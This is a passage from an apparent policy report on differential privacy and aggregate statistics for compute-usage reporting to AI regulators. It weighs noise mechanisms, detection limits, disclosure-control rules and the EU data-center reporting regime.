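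Hiding a factor of 2 takes far more noise, and one report in 20 would then be off by a factor of more than 8. The noise also biases reports upward, because doubling a figure adds more than halving it subtracts. At this noise level, the average report is 1.9 times the true figure. The provider can publish the noise distribution without weakening the privacy guarantee, so the regulator can correct the bias by dividing each report by 1.9 before adding them up.

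Adding ordinary Laplace noise with a scale of, say, 10% of the customer's use would not satisfy the definition, because the size of the noise would itself reveal the use. A customer with no use would get no noise, so its report would always be exactly zero. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, developed a general method for fitting noise to the actual data. The random factor also leaves zero unchanged, so a provider using it would have to set a small minimum, such as 0.1 units, and treat every customer below it as being at that level.

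### Reporting every month

Adding fresh noise to every report protects a steady customer less over time, because the errors average out. Suppose B uses about 3.2 units every month and the provider adds noise of scale 1 to each monthly figure. The error has a standard deviation of 1.4 units in a single report but 0.4 in the average of twelve, so after a year a rival can estimate B's monthly use quite well.

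Differential privacy quantifies this loss. Under basic composition, the epsilons of separate reports on the same data add up. Twelve monthly reports at epsilon 1 give a total epsilon of 12 for the year, and e^12 is about 163,000. At that level, there is almost no guarantee that the reports hide whether B used one more unit every month.

A regulator could instead set a privacy budget, a ceiling on the total epsilon over some period. With a budget of 1 for the year, each monthly report gets an epsilon of 1/12 and needs noise of scale 12, nearly four times B's monthly use, so the monthly figures are poor. Averaging the twelve reports gives an estimate of B's average monthly use with a standard deviation of 4.9 units. A single report of the year's total also needs noise of scale 12, because one extra unit every month changes the total by 12. Dividing that total by twelve gives an estimate with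 a standard deviation of 1.4 units. Monthly reporting under the same budget therefore makes the estimate about three and a half times less accurate.

The total of 12 depends on the privacy unit. If the noise only has to hide changes that add up to 1 unit over the whole year, such as one large experiment in March, monthly noise of scale 1 keeps the yearly epsilon at 1. A change in one month's figure does not affect the other eleven reports. Near and Darais caution that limits that reset each month do not protect activity that occurs every month, only activity within a single month. Such limits would therefore not protect a training programme, which continues from month to month.

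Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, has to grow only with the square root of the number of reports, while Laplace noise has to grow in proportion to the number itself. The Gaussian guarantee includes a second parameter, δ (delta), a small probability that the limit on the odds does not cover. But a single report needs more Gaussian noise than Laplace noise. Under the formula that Ünsal and Önen give, with epsilon close to 1 and δ at one in 100,000, the standard deviation is 4.8 units for Gaussian noise and 1.4 for Laplace. With twelve monthly reports, both need about 17 units. With 52 weekly reports, Gaussian noise needs about 35 units and Laplace noise 74.

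Privacy loss also adds up across providers. G used 6 units at each of two providers, so two noisy reports cover it. If each report hides all of G's use at that provider with an epsilon of 1, G's total privacy loss can be as high as 2. Neither provider knows about the other, so neither would know to add more noise. A regulator would have to divide the privacy budget among providers in advance, perhaps giving each an epsilon of 0.5, and reports on customers with only one provider would then be noisier than necessary.

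### Running totals and threshold alerts

Some compute rules depend on a running total, such as the compute a developer has used so far to train one model. If the provider publishes this total every month with separate noise, each total needs noise of scale 12, because one extra unit in January changes all twelve totals. The provider could instead add noise of scale 1 to each month's use and publish the running sum of the noisy months. This hides any changes that add up to 1 unit over the year, and the noise in the December total has a standard deviation of 4.9.

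With a method from research on continual counting, the error grows much more slowly as the number of reporting periods increases. The provider groups the periods into blocks of one, two, four, eight and so on, and adds noise once to each block's total. It then adds a few of these noisy totals to get any running total. The total for months 1 to 12, for example, is the sum of the blocks for months 1 to 8 and months 9 to 12. In this example, each month belongs to at most four blocks, so a change in one month affects at most four noisy totals, and noise of scale 4 is enough to hide it.

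For twelve months, the block method is worse than adding up noisy months, because the December total contains two draws of scale 4, with a combined standard deviation of 8. The method becomes worthwhile when there are many periods. With hourly figures for a year, it gives a standard deviation of 44 units, compared with 132 from adding up 8,760 noisy hours. Neither is useful for a threshold of 10 units at that privacy unit. A regulator has little reason to want hourly totals, so less frequent reporting can mostly avoid the problem that continual counting solves.

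A method that fits threshold rules better is the sparse vector technique. Roth (2011), in *The Sparse Vector Technique*, starts from the case of an analyst who asks many questions but expects only a few of the answers to matter. With the Laplace mechanism, every answer would use up privacy budget. Under the sparse vector technique, answers of "not above the threshold" cost nothing extra, however many there are. The basic version, which Wang, in *SVT, Linear Query Release (Part II) and Private Selection*, reproduces for a sensitivity of 1, works as follows:

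1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold and keep the result secret.
2. At each check, add fresh Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to the customer's current figure.
3. If the noisy figure is below the noisy threshold, report "no" and continue.
4. If it reaches the noisy threshold, report "yes" and stop.

The whole sequence of answers has a total privacy loss of ε. If a rule sets a threshold for each month's use and the sensitivity is 1 unit, the technique hides whether B used one more unit every month, even if the provider checks monthly for ten years. Separate Laplace reports would have had a total epsilon of 120 over the same period. The date of the "yes" is also uncertain, so a rival can't use it to calculate B's chip count as precisely as it could calculate A's from the crossing notice in the earlier example.

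The saving reduces accuracy. At epsilon 1, the two sources of noise together have a standard deviation of 6.3 units, compared with 1.4 for a single noisy figure. Each check also adds another chance of a false alert. Hiding changes of only 0.1 unit would reduce the standard deviation to 0.63, a more sensible level of noise for a threshold of 10.

After a "yes", the provider has to start again with new noise and use another ε of the privacy budget. A small customer may never cross the threshold, but a developer that crosses it every quarter would use up budget every quarter. The technique therefore saves the least budget for frontier developers, whose figures are the most valuable. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), the standard textbook, covers both this technique and the Laplace mechanism.

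### Microsoft's counters

The closest working precedent is a system that Microsoft introduced in 2017 to measure how many seconds people spend in each app on Windows. Collectors want to measure app use repeatedly, as they do compute use, and both change a little each time. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) describes how the system works.

Each device sends a single random bit instead of a noisy number. If x is the time spent in an app and m is the maximum possible,

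Pr[bit = 1] = 1/(e^ε + 1) + (x/m) × (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

At epsilon 1, a device's chance of sending a 1 rises from 27% with no use to 73% at maximum use. One bit reveals very little about the device that sent it, but the share of 1s among millions of devices gives a good estimate of average use.

Microsoft wanted these bits every six hours. If a device used fresh randomness each time, the collector could average its answers and work out its use. To prevent this, the device draws a random bit once for each of a few fixed values and stores it. For each report, it rounds its use to one of those values and sends the stored bit, so averaging repeated answers reveals nothing more.

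Ordinary rounding would distort the results if many people had similar use, so each device adds its own random offset before rounding. For example, if the maximum is 20 units and the only rounded values are 0 and 20, use rounds up when the sum of use and offset reaches 20. With an offset of 12, customer B's 9.5 units become 21.5 and round up to 20, while 7 units would become 19 and round down to 0. Another customer with an offset of 5 would round down in both cases. Across all possible offsets, 9.5 units round up 47.5% of the time (9.5 divided by 20), so the average remains 9.5.

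This offset addresses a weakness of coarse ranges. When C's use grew at a known rate, a rival could calculate the amount from the quarter in which it passed a public edge. If C had its own secret edge, the date of the change would reveal much less. Ding and colleagues make the same point about a person's age in days, which, like the total compute spent on a model, only goes up. But a secret edge cannot serve as a legal threshold, because legal thresholds have to be public.

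Remembered answers do not satisfy the full definition of differential privacy. If a device's bit changes, the collector knows for certain that the device's use has changed, though not the old or new amount. To make the time of a change uncertain, Microsoft's system also flips each bit with 20% probability before sending it. Ding and colleagues state that this lowers the epsilon of a single round from 1 to 0.686, though their formula gives about 0.57.

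Over a long period, the system guarantees only that a user is hard to distinguish from others with the same behaviour pattern, meaning those whose rounded use changed on the same days. This guarantee also weakens with each additional rounded value a user passes through. In data on 3 million users over 31 days, more than 2 million had rounded use that never changed, so they were well hidden among each other. Between 1% and 5% of users shared their pattern with at most one other user.

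Most frontier developers would be in that last group, because there are so few of them and their use grows quickly and unevenly. Accuracy also depends on how many devices or customers report. For 3 million devices and a six-hour maximum, the error formula in Ding and colleagues puts the estimated average within 37 seconds of the true average 95% of the time, before the extra flips. For six customers and a maximum of 20 units, the same formula gives a margin of error of 24 units, which is more than the whole scale.

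Other well-known deployments, some older than Microsoft's, also draw on data from large numbers of people. Ünsal and Önen list Google's Chrome browser, Apple's iOS, LinkedIn and a project of the US Census Bureau among the users of differential privacy. In a single-author preprint, *An Architecture for Privacy-Preserving Telemetry Scheme*, Odoh (2025) extends Apple's method by sending randomised data through a relay, so that the server cannot tell which device it came from. The scheme counts how often events occur and does not track changing quantities. Hiding the sender would also defeat the purpose of a usage report, because a regulator enforcing a threshold must know which customer each figure belongs to.

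Even in these established uses, NIST sees a lack of standards as an obstacle to adoption. Nobody appears to have specified or deployed a differentially private reporting scheme for AI compute. A specification would need to name the privacy unit, epsilon, a cap if the scheme hides a customer's whole use, the period after which the budget resets, and the party that draws the noise. Customers and regulators would probably disagree most about the privacy unit. Customers would want one wide enough to hide the true size of a run, but a width of 2 or 3 units is enough to cover the difference between A, which crossed the threshold, and B, which did not.

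## How much detection survives the noise

If a regulator has only the same report as a rival, noise that keeps the rival from telling A's 12 units from B's 9.5 also keeps the regulator from telling them apart. Differential privacy limits how well any test can distinguish two protected cases. Detecting a training run is such a test, because the regulator has to distinguish a customer that did the run from one that didn't. So if the noise protects the presence of the run, it limits how often the regulator can detect the run from the report.

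The ceiling on detection is a mathematical result, so better software cannot raise it. But it applies only to detection from the report itself, and a regulator may have other evidence, such as a tip from an employee or a data center's power bills. The ceiling also depends on how large a change the noise is designed to hide. For example, noise designed to hide a change of 1 unit does not hide a 12-unit run.

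### The ceiling on detection

Take two neighbouring cases, one in which a customer has crossed the threshold and a harmless one in which it hasn't. The regulator decides in advance which reports will make it flag a customer. Let d be the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The derivation in *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) applies the definition of differential privacy twice. For the reports that the regulator flags, the definition gives

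d ≤ e^ε × f

For the reports that it lets pass, the harmless customer has a probability of 1 − f and the other customer 1 − d, so

1 − f ≤ e^ε × (1 − d), or d ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − f)

Both limits apply, so the detection rate is at most the smaller of e^ε × f and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − f).

| Epsilon | Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms | At 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
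| 0.1 | 1.1% | 5.5% | 22% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 14% | 54% |
| 3 | 20% | 95% | 96% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

A regulator that ignored the reports and flagged 1% of customers at random would detect 1% of crossings. At an epsilon of 1, the best possible test with the same 1% false-alarm rate detects only 2.7%. At an epsilon of 5, it can detect nearly all crossings, but the noise then hides very little from a rival. At an epsilon of 3, it can detect 20% of crossings with a 1% false-alarm rate and 95% with a 5% rate, so the false-alarm rate a regulator will accept can matter as much as epsilon.

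Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved that detection cannot exceed e^ε times the false-alarm rate, even if the tester knows exactly how the noise works. A designer therefore can't keep the privacy guarantee and exceed this rate of detection by choosing different noise. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, also proved the converse, that a procedure is differentially private if both limits hold for every pair of neighbouring cases and every possible flagging rule.

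Some kinds of noise can allow less detection than the ceiling. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which explains the guarantees behind the 2020 US Census, gives a formula for detection under Gaussian noise. When Gaussian noise hides a change of 1 unit at an epsilon close to 1, a test with a 1% false alarm rate would detect that change 1.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% under Laplace noise.

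The Census Bureau chose much weaker protection. If it had used ordinary Gaussian noise at its final settings for the 2020 redistricting data, then by the same formula, a test with a 1% false alarm rate could detect a change in one person's record up to 49% of the time. This assumes the attacker already knows everyone else's record. Still, the Bureau's choice suggests that an official body may settle for far less protection than an epsilon of 1.

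### A flag at 10 units

Suppose the regulator flags every customer whose noisy figure exceeds the 10-unit threshold. For a customer below the threshold, the probability of a flag is

½ × e^(−distance to the threshold ÷ noise scale)

and for a customer above it, the probability is 1 minus that amount. The table compares noise that hides a change of 1 unit with noise that hides a customer's whole use up to 20 units, both at an epsilon of 1.

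| Customer | True use (units) | Chance of a flag, noise of scale 1 | Chance of a flag, noise of scale 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 93% | 55% |
| B | 9.5 | 30% | 49% |
| C | 6 | 1% | 41% |
| D | 1.5 | Under 0.1% | 33% |
| E | 0.6 | Under 0.1% | 31% |
| F | 0.4 | Under 0.1% | 31% |

A test can still work under noise of scale 1 because the noise hides large differences less well than small ones. A and C differ by 6 units, so the limit on how well any test can tell them apart is the one for an epsilon of 6, which allows almost perfect detection. Only B is close enough to the threshold for the noise to often put it on the wrong side. A frontier run of 100 units would almost certainly be flagged.

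With noise of scale 20, the reports are nearly useless for detection. The regulator would flag A slightly more than half the time, and F, which used 4% of the threshold amount, nearly a third of the time. About 23% of its flags would concern A, compared with 17% if it chose at random. Because of the 20-unit cap, it would flag even a frontier run only 70% of the time.

The regulator can move the flag to a different level, but it then trades one error for the other. Ünsal and Önen (2021), in *A Statistical Threshold for Adversarial Classification in Laplace Mechanisms*, derive the level that gives a chosen false-alarm rate f below one half:

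flag level = harmless figure + noise scale × ln(1 ÷ 2f)

At a noise scale of 1, the regulator has to set its threshold for flagging reports 3.9 units above the harmless customer's figure to keep false alarms at 1%. If the harmless customer is B, the threshold is 13.4 units and the regulator catches A 12% of the time. If the harmless customer is C, the threshold is 9.9 units and the regulator catches A 94% of the time. Since the noise and false-alarm rate are the same in both cases, a claimed detection rate means little unless the size of the harmless runs is also given.

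The figures so far assume that the provider's accounts are exact. With the 15% accounting error assumed earlier, adding noise of scale 1 lowers A's chance of a flag only from 87% to about 82%, and raises B's from 36% to about 40%. The regulator therefore loses less from modest noise than the table suggests, because compute figures are already inexact. Noise of scale 20 is far larger than any plausible accounting error, so this argument does little to justify it.

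### Flagging an innocent customer by chance

B never crossed the threshold, and its provider knows this, but noise of scale 1 still gives B a 30% chance of being flagged each quarter. If its use stays at 9.5 units and the provider draws fresh noise each quarter, B has a 76% chance of at least one flag in a year. Another customer with the same use might get none. B can show that it stayed below the threshold by sharing its exact records, but that reveals the information the noise was meant to protect.

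With noise of scale 20, the objection also applies to customers far from the threshold, such as F, which would have a 77% chance of being flagged within a year.

False alarms make up a larger share of flags when crossings are rare. Because the detection rate is at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate, a flag can multiply the odds that a customer has crossed by at most e^ε. Suppose one customer in 100 has crossed and the noise hides each customer's whole use. At an epsilon of 1, at least 97 in 100 flags will be false alarms. Even at an epsilon of 5, at least 40 in 100 will be.

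Random selection can be fair when being selected implies no wrongdoing, as in routine chemical-weapons inspections. A regulator could likewise treat a noisy flag as selection for an audit with a known probability, provided it didn't publish the flags or attach penalties to them. But a regulator that wants random audits can simply hold a lottery weighted toward large customers. Noisy flags improve on that lottery only if they give useful information about who is near the threshold, which they do with noise of scale 1 but barely do with noise of scale 20.

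### Several providers and repeated reports

If a developer uses several providers, the regulator has to add up their reports, and the errors add up as well. In the table, each provider adds independent noise of scale 1.

| Providers supplying the customer | Standard deviation of the noise in the total (units) | Chance of a flag, true total 12 | True total 9.5 | True total 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
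| 1 | 1.4 | 93% | 30% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 86% | 38% | 3% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 68% | 45% | 18% |

G has 6 units at each of two providers, for a total of 12. The regulator would flag G 86% of the time, but never if each provider reported only whether its own supply had crossed the threshold. As with coarse ranges, the regulator would first have to link the two reports, and a flag would not prove that all 12 units went to a single run.

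If providers hide who their customers are by also filing noisy figures for companies they did not supply, every company's total becomes noisier. With ten such providers, a regulator adding up the reports on A would flag it 68% of the time, even though all of A's compute came from one of them.

Providers can avoid this extra noise by splitting a single draw of noise among their reports. *Adversarial Classification Under Differential Privacy* (Giraldo, Cardenas and colleagues, 2020) simulated this approach in an electricity network with 1,405 households. Each smart meter added a small share of noise, chosen so that the shares summed to one draw of Laplace noise. If compute providers did the same, the regulator would again flag a 12-unit total 93% of the time. However, each share is too small to protect the report it is added to, so the providers would need encryption or a trusted intermediary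 to stop anyone from reading individual reports.

Repeated reports raise the limit on detection because their epsilons add up. If a difference of 1 unit is present in every reporting period and each report has an epsilon of 1, four quarterly reports have a total epsilon of at most 4. That total would allow up to 55% detection at a 1% false alarm rate. Kairouz and colleagues derived the exact limit for a series of reports, which for four is lower, at 32%. The exact limit is 84% for twelve monthly reports, compared with 2.7% for one. The regulator can detect more only because the reports give less privacy, so every other reader can learn just as much.

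Collecting data on more customers is a better remedy for questions about developers as a group, but it doesn't help a regulator find out whether A crossed the threshold. *The Test of Tests* (2023) describes a general way to make a statistical test private by running it on separate parts of the data. At an epsilon of 1, the private version needs at most five times as much data to match an ordinary test with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) and a 5% false alarm rate. A regulator could use such a test to check whether developers cluster just below the threshold, provided one trusted party held their exact figures. Without noise, a test had a 77% chance of detecting four avoiders among 30 runs, so a private test of similar strength might need about 150 runs.

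### Room for concealed changes

The calculations above assume that the provider reports honestly and adds the noise as promised. If someone alters the figure before the noise is added, the regulator may try to detect the change by comparing the report with the figure it expected. Noise makes this harder, because an honest report can also be far from the expected figure.

Giraldo and colleagues measured the effect with traffic data from 27 sensors on a California freeway. In their simulation, an attacker controlled 15 sensors for two hours and tried to make the road look congested. The monitoring system had a false-alarm rate of 2%, and the attack was allowed to raise the chance of an alarm by at most one percentage point. Without privacy noise, the attacker could add 2.37 vehicles per mile per lane to the estimated traffic. With Gaussian noise at an epsilon of 0.4, the attacker could add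 38.3, about 16 times as many. This road becomes congested at 30 vehicles per mile per lane, so the false readings would have made it look congested to operators when it was not.

With a detector designed for the noise, the same attack gave the impression of slight congestion instead of a jam. Weaker privacy also helped. With the ordinary detector, raising epsilon from 0.1 to 0.4 cut the largest change that could be concealed by about 75%, as expected if that limit is proportional to the noise. In the electricity simulation, too, concealed changes had little effect without noise and a significant effect with it, and the better detector reduced the damage without removing it.

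The results are for a very capable attacker, who sees both the true and the noisy data and knows how the detector works. A compute provider that wanted to misreport would also see both, so the assumption is less extreme here than it may be for a traffic sensor. But B would not be this kind of attacker, because a customer that keeps a run below the threshold alters no data. Even a perfect detector of false reports would not flag B's figure.

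Ünsal and Önen calculated how the chance of detection depends on epsilon and the size of the change. With Laplace noise of scale 1 and 1% false alarms, their formulas give a 5% chance of detecting a change of 1.6 units when the regulator knows its direction. If the regulator must watch for both over-reporting and under-reporting, the chance falls to about 3%. At an epsilon of 0.015, they found detection close to random guessing.

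Gaussian noise can hide a larger alteration to a single report than Laplace noise can. *Adversarial Classification under Gaussian Mechanism* (Ünsal and Önen, 2022) shows that the largest change that escapes detection, at given error rates, is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. With Gaussian noise that hides a change of 1 unit at an epsilon close to 1, an alteration of 3.3 units would have a 5% chance of being detected at a 1% false alarm rate. That alteration is twice as large as with Laplace noise, and larger than the gap between A and B.

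Both results assume that the exact true answer is available to compare with the report, and the journal version, *Calibrating the Attack to Sensitivity in Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ünsal and Önen, 2022), keeps this assumption. A compute regulator doesn't have the true answer, which is why it needs the report. It might have an estimate based on chip purchases or power use, but errors in that estimate would let a dishonest provider misreport by even more without being detected.

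### Protecting less, or protecting fewer customers

A regulator can raise the ceiling by narrowing what the noise protects, most simply by using a smaller privacy unit. If the noise hid a change of 0.1 unit at an epsilon of 1, the regulator would flag A practically always and B 0.3% of the time. But detection would improve because the reports revealed most of what B wants to keep secret. B's reports would be within 0.3 units of the truth 95% of the time. At the rental price assumed earlier, a rival could estimate the cost of B's run at about $247 million, give or take $8 million. With noise of scale 1, the margin would be about $78 million.

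Another possibility is to protect only customers below the threshold. *One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis and colleagues, 2017) defines a form of privacy that protects only records marked as sensitive. If the sensitive records are those of customers that have not crossed the threshold, the limit d ≤ e^ε × f no longer applies, and only d ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − f) remains. A provider could reach the remaining limit by reporting each crossing with probability 1 − e^(−ε) and reporting nothing otherwise. The regulator would then detect 63% of crossings at an epsilon of 1 and 95% at an epsilon of 3, with no false alarms.

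This answers the fairness objection, since B would never get a flag if the accounts were exact. But an ordinary threshold-crossing report also gives B and F the same answer, and it detects every crossing. The one-sided version misses 37% of crossings at an epsilon of 1 so that readers cannot conclude from the absence of a flag that a customer stayed below 10 units. Few customers are likely to value that enough to justify the missed crossings. B's protection from being flagged also ends at the threshold, so an accounting error that put B at 10.1 units would remove it.

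Kearns and colleagues also divide people into protected and targeted groups in *Private Algorithms for the Protected in Social Network Search* (2016). Their method searches the social connections of known targets to find others. It adds noise when ranking people for examination, and a resource-intensive examination then confirms whether each person selected is a target. The published list contains only confirmed targets, and the noise limits how much the list reveals about everyone else.

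A compute regulator could start from a known crossing and examine customers with links to it, such as a shared owner or a partly trained model that passed between them. This might help with structured runs, where the evidence is spread over several accounts. An innocent customer could still be examined by chance, and the examiner would see its exact records, although its name would stay off the published list. The method also needs a first known crossing and a map of the links, neither of which the usage reports provide.

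In *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (2019), Asif and colleagues show that ordinary differential privacy cannot identify anomalous records accurately, and propose a weaker guarantee called sensitive privacy. It protects records that are normal, or that would become normal after a small change to the rest of the data, but allows clear outliers to be identified. A 100-unit run among the six customers would probably be such an outlier, while A's 12 units might not be, because they are so close to B's 9.5. Whether a run is anomalous depends on the other runs, so this method can miss runs that cross a fixed legal threshold. If ten developers trained 100-unit runs, none of them would look unusual, although all had crossed the threshold. The largest customers, which have the most to hide, would also lose protection.

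### Exact figures for the regulator, noise for everyone else

The ceiling applies only to those who rely on the noisy report. If the regulator receives exact figures and adds noise only to what it publishes, it can always flag A and never flag B, as long as the underlying accounts are exact. The noise can then be as wide as customers like, because nobody uses the public figure to enforce the threshold. However, the regulator would hold the file of exact figures that worried Sastry and colleagues, and a visible duty such as publishing a safety plan would still reveal that A had crossed the threshold.

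A less exposed arrangement gives the regulator an exact yes-or-no answer on the threshold and a noisy figure for the amount. The regulator would identify A without error. With noise of scale 1, if it audited the customer with the highest noisy figure among those that had not crossed the threshold, it would choose B about 96% of the time. With only yes-or-no answers it would choose B one time in five, and with the coarse ranges half the time. Someone who stole the file would learn that B was below 10 units and could usually estimate B's use only to within about 3 units.

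## Publishing only aggregate statistics

An aggregate statistic is a total, count or average over several customers or providers. In the example, an authority could publish that the provider's six customers used 30 units in the quarter, without publishing how much each customer used.

If the regulator collects the six exact figures and publishes only their total, it can still flag A, and the details are hidden only from competitors and the public. If the regulator receives only the total, a thief would find no customer's figure in its files, but the regulator could not tell whether anyone had crossed the threshold, because the 30 units could be one run of 30 or thirty runs of 1.

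Totals can't identify individual runs, but many policy questions don't require that. Heim and colleagues write that a government could learn national trends in compute use from providers' records, which could help it decide, for example, how to distribute computing power. An energy planner needs to know how much electricity data centers will draw and where. At the effective rate used earlier, 30 units take about 96,000 H100 chips running all quarter. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, together they draw a steady load of about 135 megawatts, regardless of which customers use them. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* cites such a total from the International Energy Agency, which expects EU data centers' yearly electricity use to grow from 68 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 114 by 2030.

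A competition authority might want to know how concentrated the market is. In the example, the three largest customers account for 92% of all use.

### What a competitor can subtract

Suppose the authority publishes a total of 21.5 units for customers that each used more than 8. B subtracts its own 9.5 and learns that A used 12. B doesn't need to know how many customers the total covers, because two others would have used more than 16 units between them. A can work out B's use in the same way. An outsider who knows that the total covers two customers learns that each used between 8 and 13.5 units.

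Adding C raises the total to 27.5 units, and B can work out only that A and C used 18 together. But if B and C share their figures, they can again work out A's. A provider that also develops AI models doesn't need a partner, because it knows how much all its customers used and can subtract that from a national total.

Changes in a total can reveal as much as the total itself. If the provider's total rises from 30 to 36 units in the quarter when G becomes a customer, and the other customers' use is known to be steady, G used about 6 units.

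Publishing a measure of concentration can also reveal information about individual customers. The Herfindahl index, a common measure, is the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.303 for the six customers. B can multiply this by the square of total use, 30², to get 273, the sum of the squares of each customer's use. Subtracting the square of its own use leaves 183. The other customers used 20.5 units in total, so the largest of them used at least 183 ÷ 20.5, or 8.9 units, and at most √183, or 13.5. From the total alone, B would have known only that A used no more than 20.5.

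### When statisticians withhold a total

National statistical offices have the same problem when they publish the turnover of an industry with only a few firms. They test each total before release, and if it reveals too much about one firm, they suppress it by leaving its table cell blank.

The minimum-count rule usually requires at least three contributors, because if there were only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. The dominance rule suppresses a total if the largest few contributors account for more than a set share of it, such as 90% for the largest two.

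The p-per-cent rule suppresses a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within p per cent. The second-largest contributor can usually make the best estimate of the largest. If T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest figures, the second-largest contributor knows that x₁ is at most T − x₂. This estimate is too high by the amount that everyone else contributed, so the total is unsafe if

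T − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

The table applies all three rules, with a minimum of three contributors, a limit of 90% for the two largest, and p set at 10.

| Customers in the total | Total (units) | Share of the two largest | Error when the second largest estimates the largest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 30 | 72% | 71% | Publish |
| A, B | 21.5 | 100% | 0% | Suppress (fails all three rules) |
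| A, B, C | 27.5 | 78% | 50% | Publish |
| A, E, F | 13 | 97% | 3% | Suppress (dominance and p-per-cent) |
| All six, if A had used 100 units | 118 | 93% | 8.5% | Suppress (dominance and p-per-cent) |

Counting contributors is therefore not enough to show that a total is safe to publish. If A, E and F were the only customers in a region, E could estimate A's use at 12.4 units. A single frontier run can make even the total for all six customers unsafe to publish.

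Suppressing one figure may not hide it. Suppose the authority publishes the overall total of 30 units and wants to split it between customers above 8 units and customers at or below 8. It suppresses the first figure because only A and B contribute to it. The second figure, 8.5 units from C, D, E and F, passes all three rules, but anyone can subtract it from 30 to recover the suppressed 21.5. The authority therefore has to suppress the 8.5 as well, which statisticians call secondary suppression, and only the overall total is left.

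In a table that also divides use by region and gives totals for every row and column, a blank cell needs a second blank in its row and another in its column. The same is true of those blanks, so hiding one unsafe figure means blanking at least four cells. The additional hidden figures must also be large enough, because if readers know that the other hidden figure in a row is at most 1 unit, they can work out the unsafe figure to within 1 unit.

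### The EU's data-center database

The EU already collects detailed records from data centers for energy policy and publishes only aggregates. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report each year on their energy use, water use and installed power, among other things. The Commission can see every data center's figures, and each member state can see those from its own territory, but both must keep them confidential. The public sees the number of data centers that reported and their distribution by size, along with total installed power, energy use and water use for each country and for the whole EU. It also sees average efficiency, including power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing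 equipment.

The regulation allows an average for one type or size of data center only if the category contains at least three data centers. This minimum-count rule counts data centers, not companies, so three sites with the same owner are enough. National totals have no minimum, so if only two data centers in a country reported, each operator could subtract its own energy use from the total and learn the other's. The regulation also includes no dominance or p-per-cent test for these totals.

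The size categories are coarse ranges, and the highest covers everything above 10 megawatts. The example's 135-megawatt load would fall in the same category as an 11-megawatt site, even if all of it were at one data center.

*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces the confidentiality clause to Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope, which proposed identical wording early in 2024. The Commission's earlier draft already provided for aggregated publication, but the new clause also aimed to stop people from obtaining individual figures through freedom of information requests. Ten legal scholars told the reporters that the clause could breach EU transparency rules, and several cited the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. *MEPs demand Commission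 scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament have since asked the Commission to remove the clause. The treaty argument would apply to compute figures only if they counted as environmental information.

Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that operators might stop reporting if the Commission published individual figures. But even with confidentiality, only about 770 data centers had reported by April 2026, 36% of those that should have, and the Commission considered only 80% of the data reliable. Totals with such gaps are a poor guide even to trends, since they can rise simply because more operators have started to report.

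In September 2026 the European Commission published a further regulation, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which would give each data center a public label. The label would show PUE and grade it from A (1.15 or less) to G (more than 1.9), according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) reports that everything not on the label, including total electricity use, would stay confidential. The scheme was still a proposal on 9 November. According to Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026), the first labels were expected from August 2027.

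A label can show a data center's name and power usage effectiveness (PUE) without revealing its size, since a 1-megawatt site and a 100-megawatt site can both have a PUE of 1.2. But anyone who learns the site's total electricity use from another source, such as a permit, can divide it by the PUE to find how much electricity its computers used.

### Could nine providers pass these rules?

Seferis and Fist assumed that fewer than ten providers could host frontier training. Heim and colleagues list nine firms as the most notable operators of very large data centers: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Apple, Meta, Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. A total for all nine would meet a minimum count of three.

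Whether the total passed the other rules would depend on how unequal the firms were. If each firm were a third the size of the next larger one, the top two would have 89% of the total, and the second-largest could estimate the largest to within 17%. The total would narrowly pass at the limits used above. If each were a quarter the size of the next larger one, those figures would be 94% and 8%, and the total would fail.

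More detailed figures would be harder to publish. Three of the nine firms are Chinese, so a total for the American firms has only six contributors. Dividing that total by state, or separating training from other work, would probably leave many cells with only one or two firms, and secondary suppression would remove others. An authority might therefore be able to publish a national total but not most of the detail that energy planners and competition authorities want.

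These rules also don't protect a provider that considers its own total a secret. *Obfuscatory obscanturism* (Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein, 2012) describes what Google did to avoid revealing the size of its whole fleet when it gave researchers 29 days of job records in November 2011. That size could reveal information about Google's finances and capabilities to competitors, customers and suppliers. Google therefore released data from a single cluster of about 11,000 computers, choosing an older one without unusual hardware. It also replaced the names of users and jobs with codes, divided machine sizes by the largest in the data, and reduced their precision.

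Reiss and colleagues expected the rescaling to fail for processor use. Many tasks keep one processor core fully busy, so the data have a spike at that level. A reader who recognises the spike can convert every other figure back to real units. The spike was still visible when the researchers grouped the measurements into intervals a fifth of a core wide.

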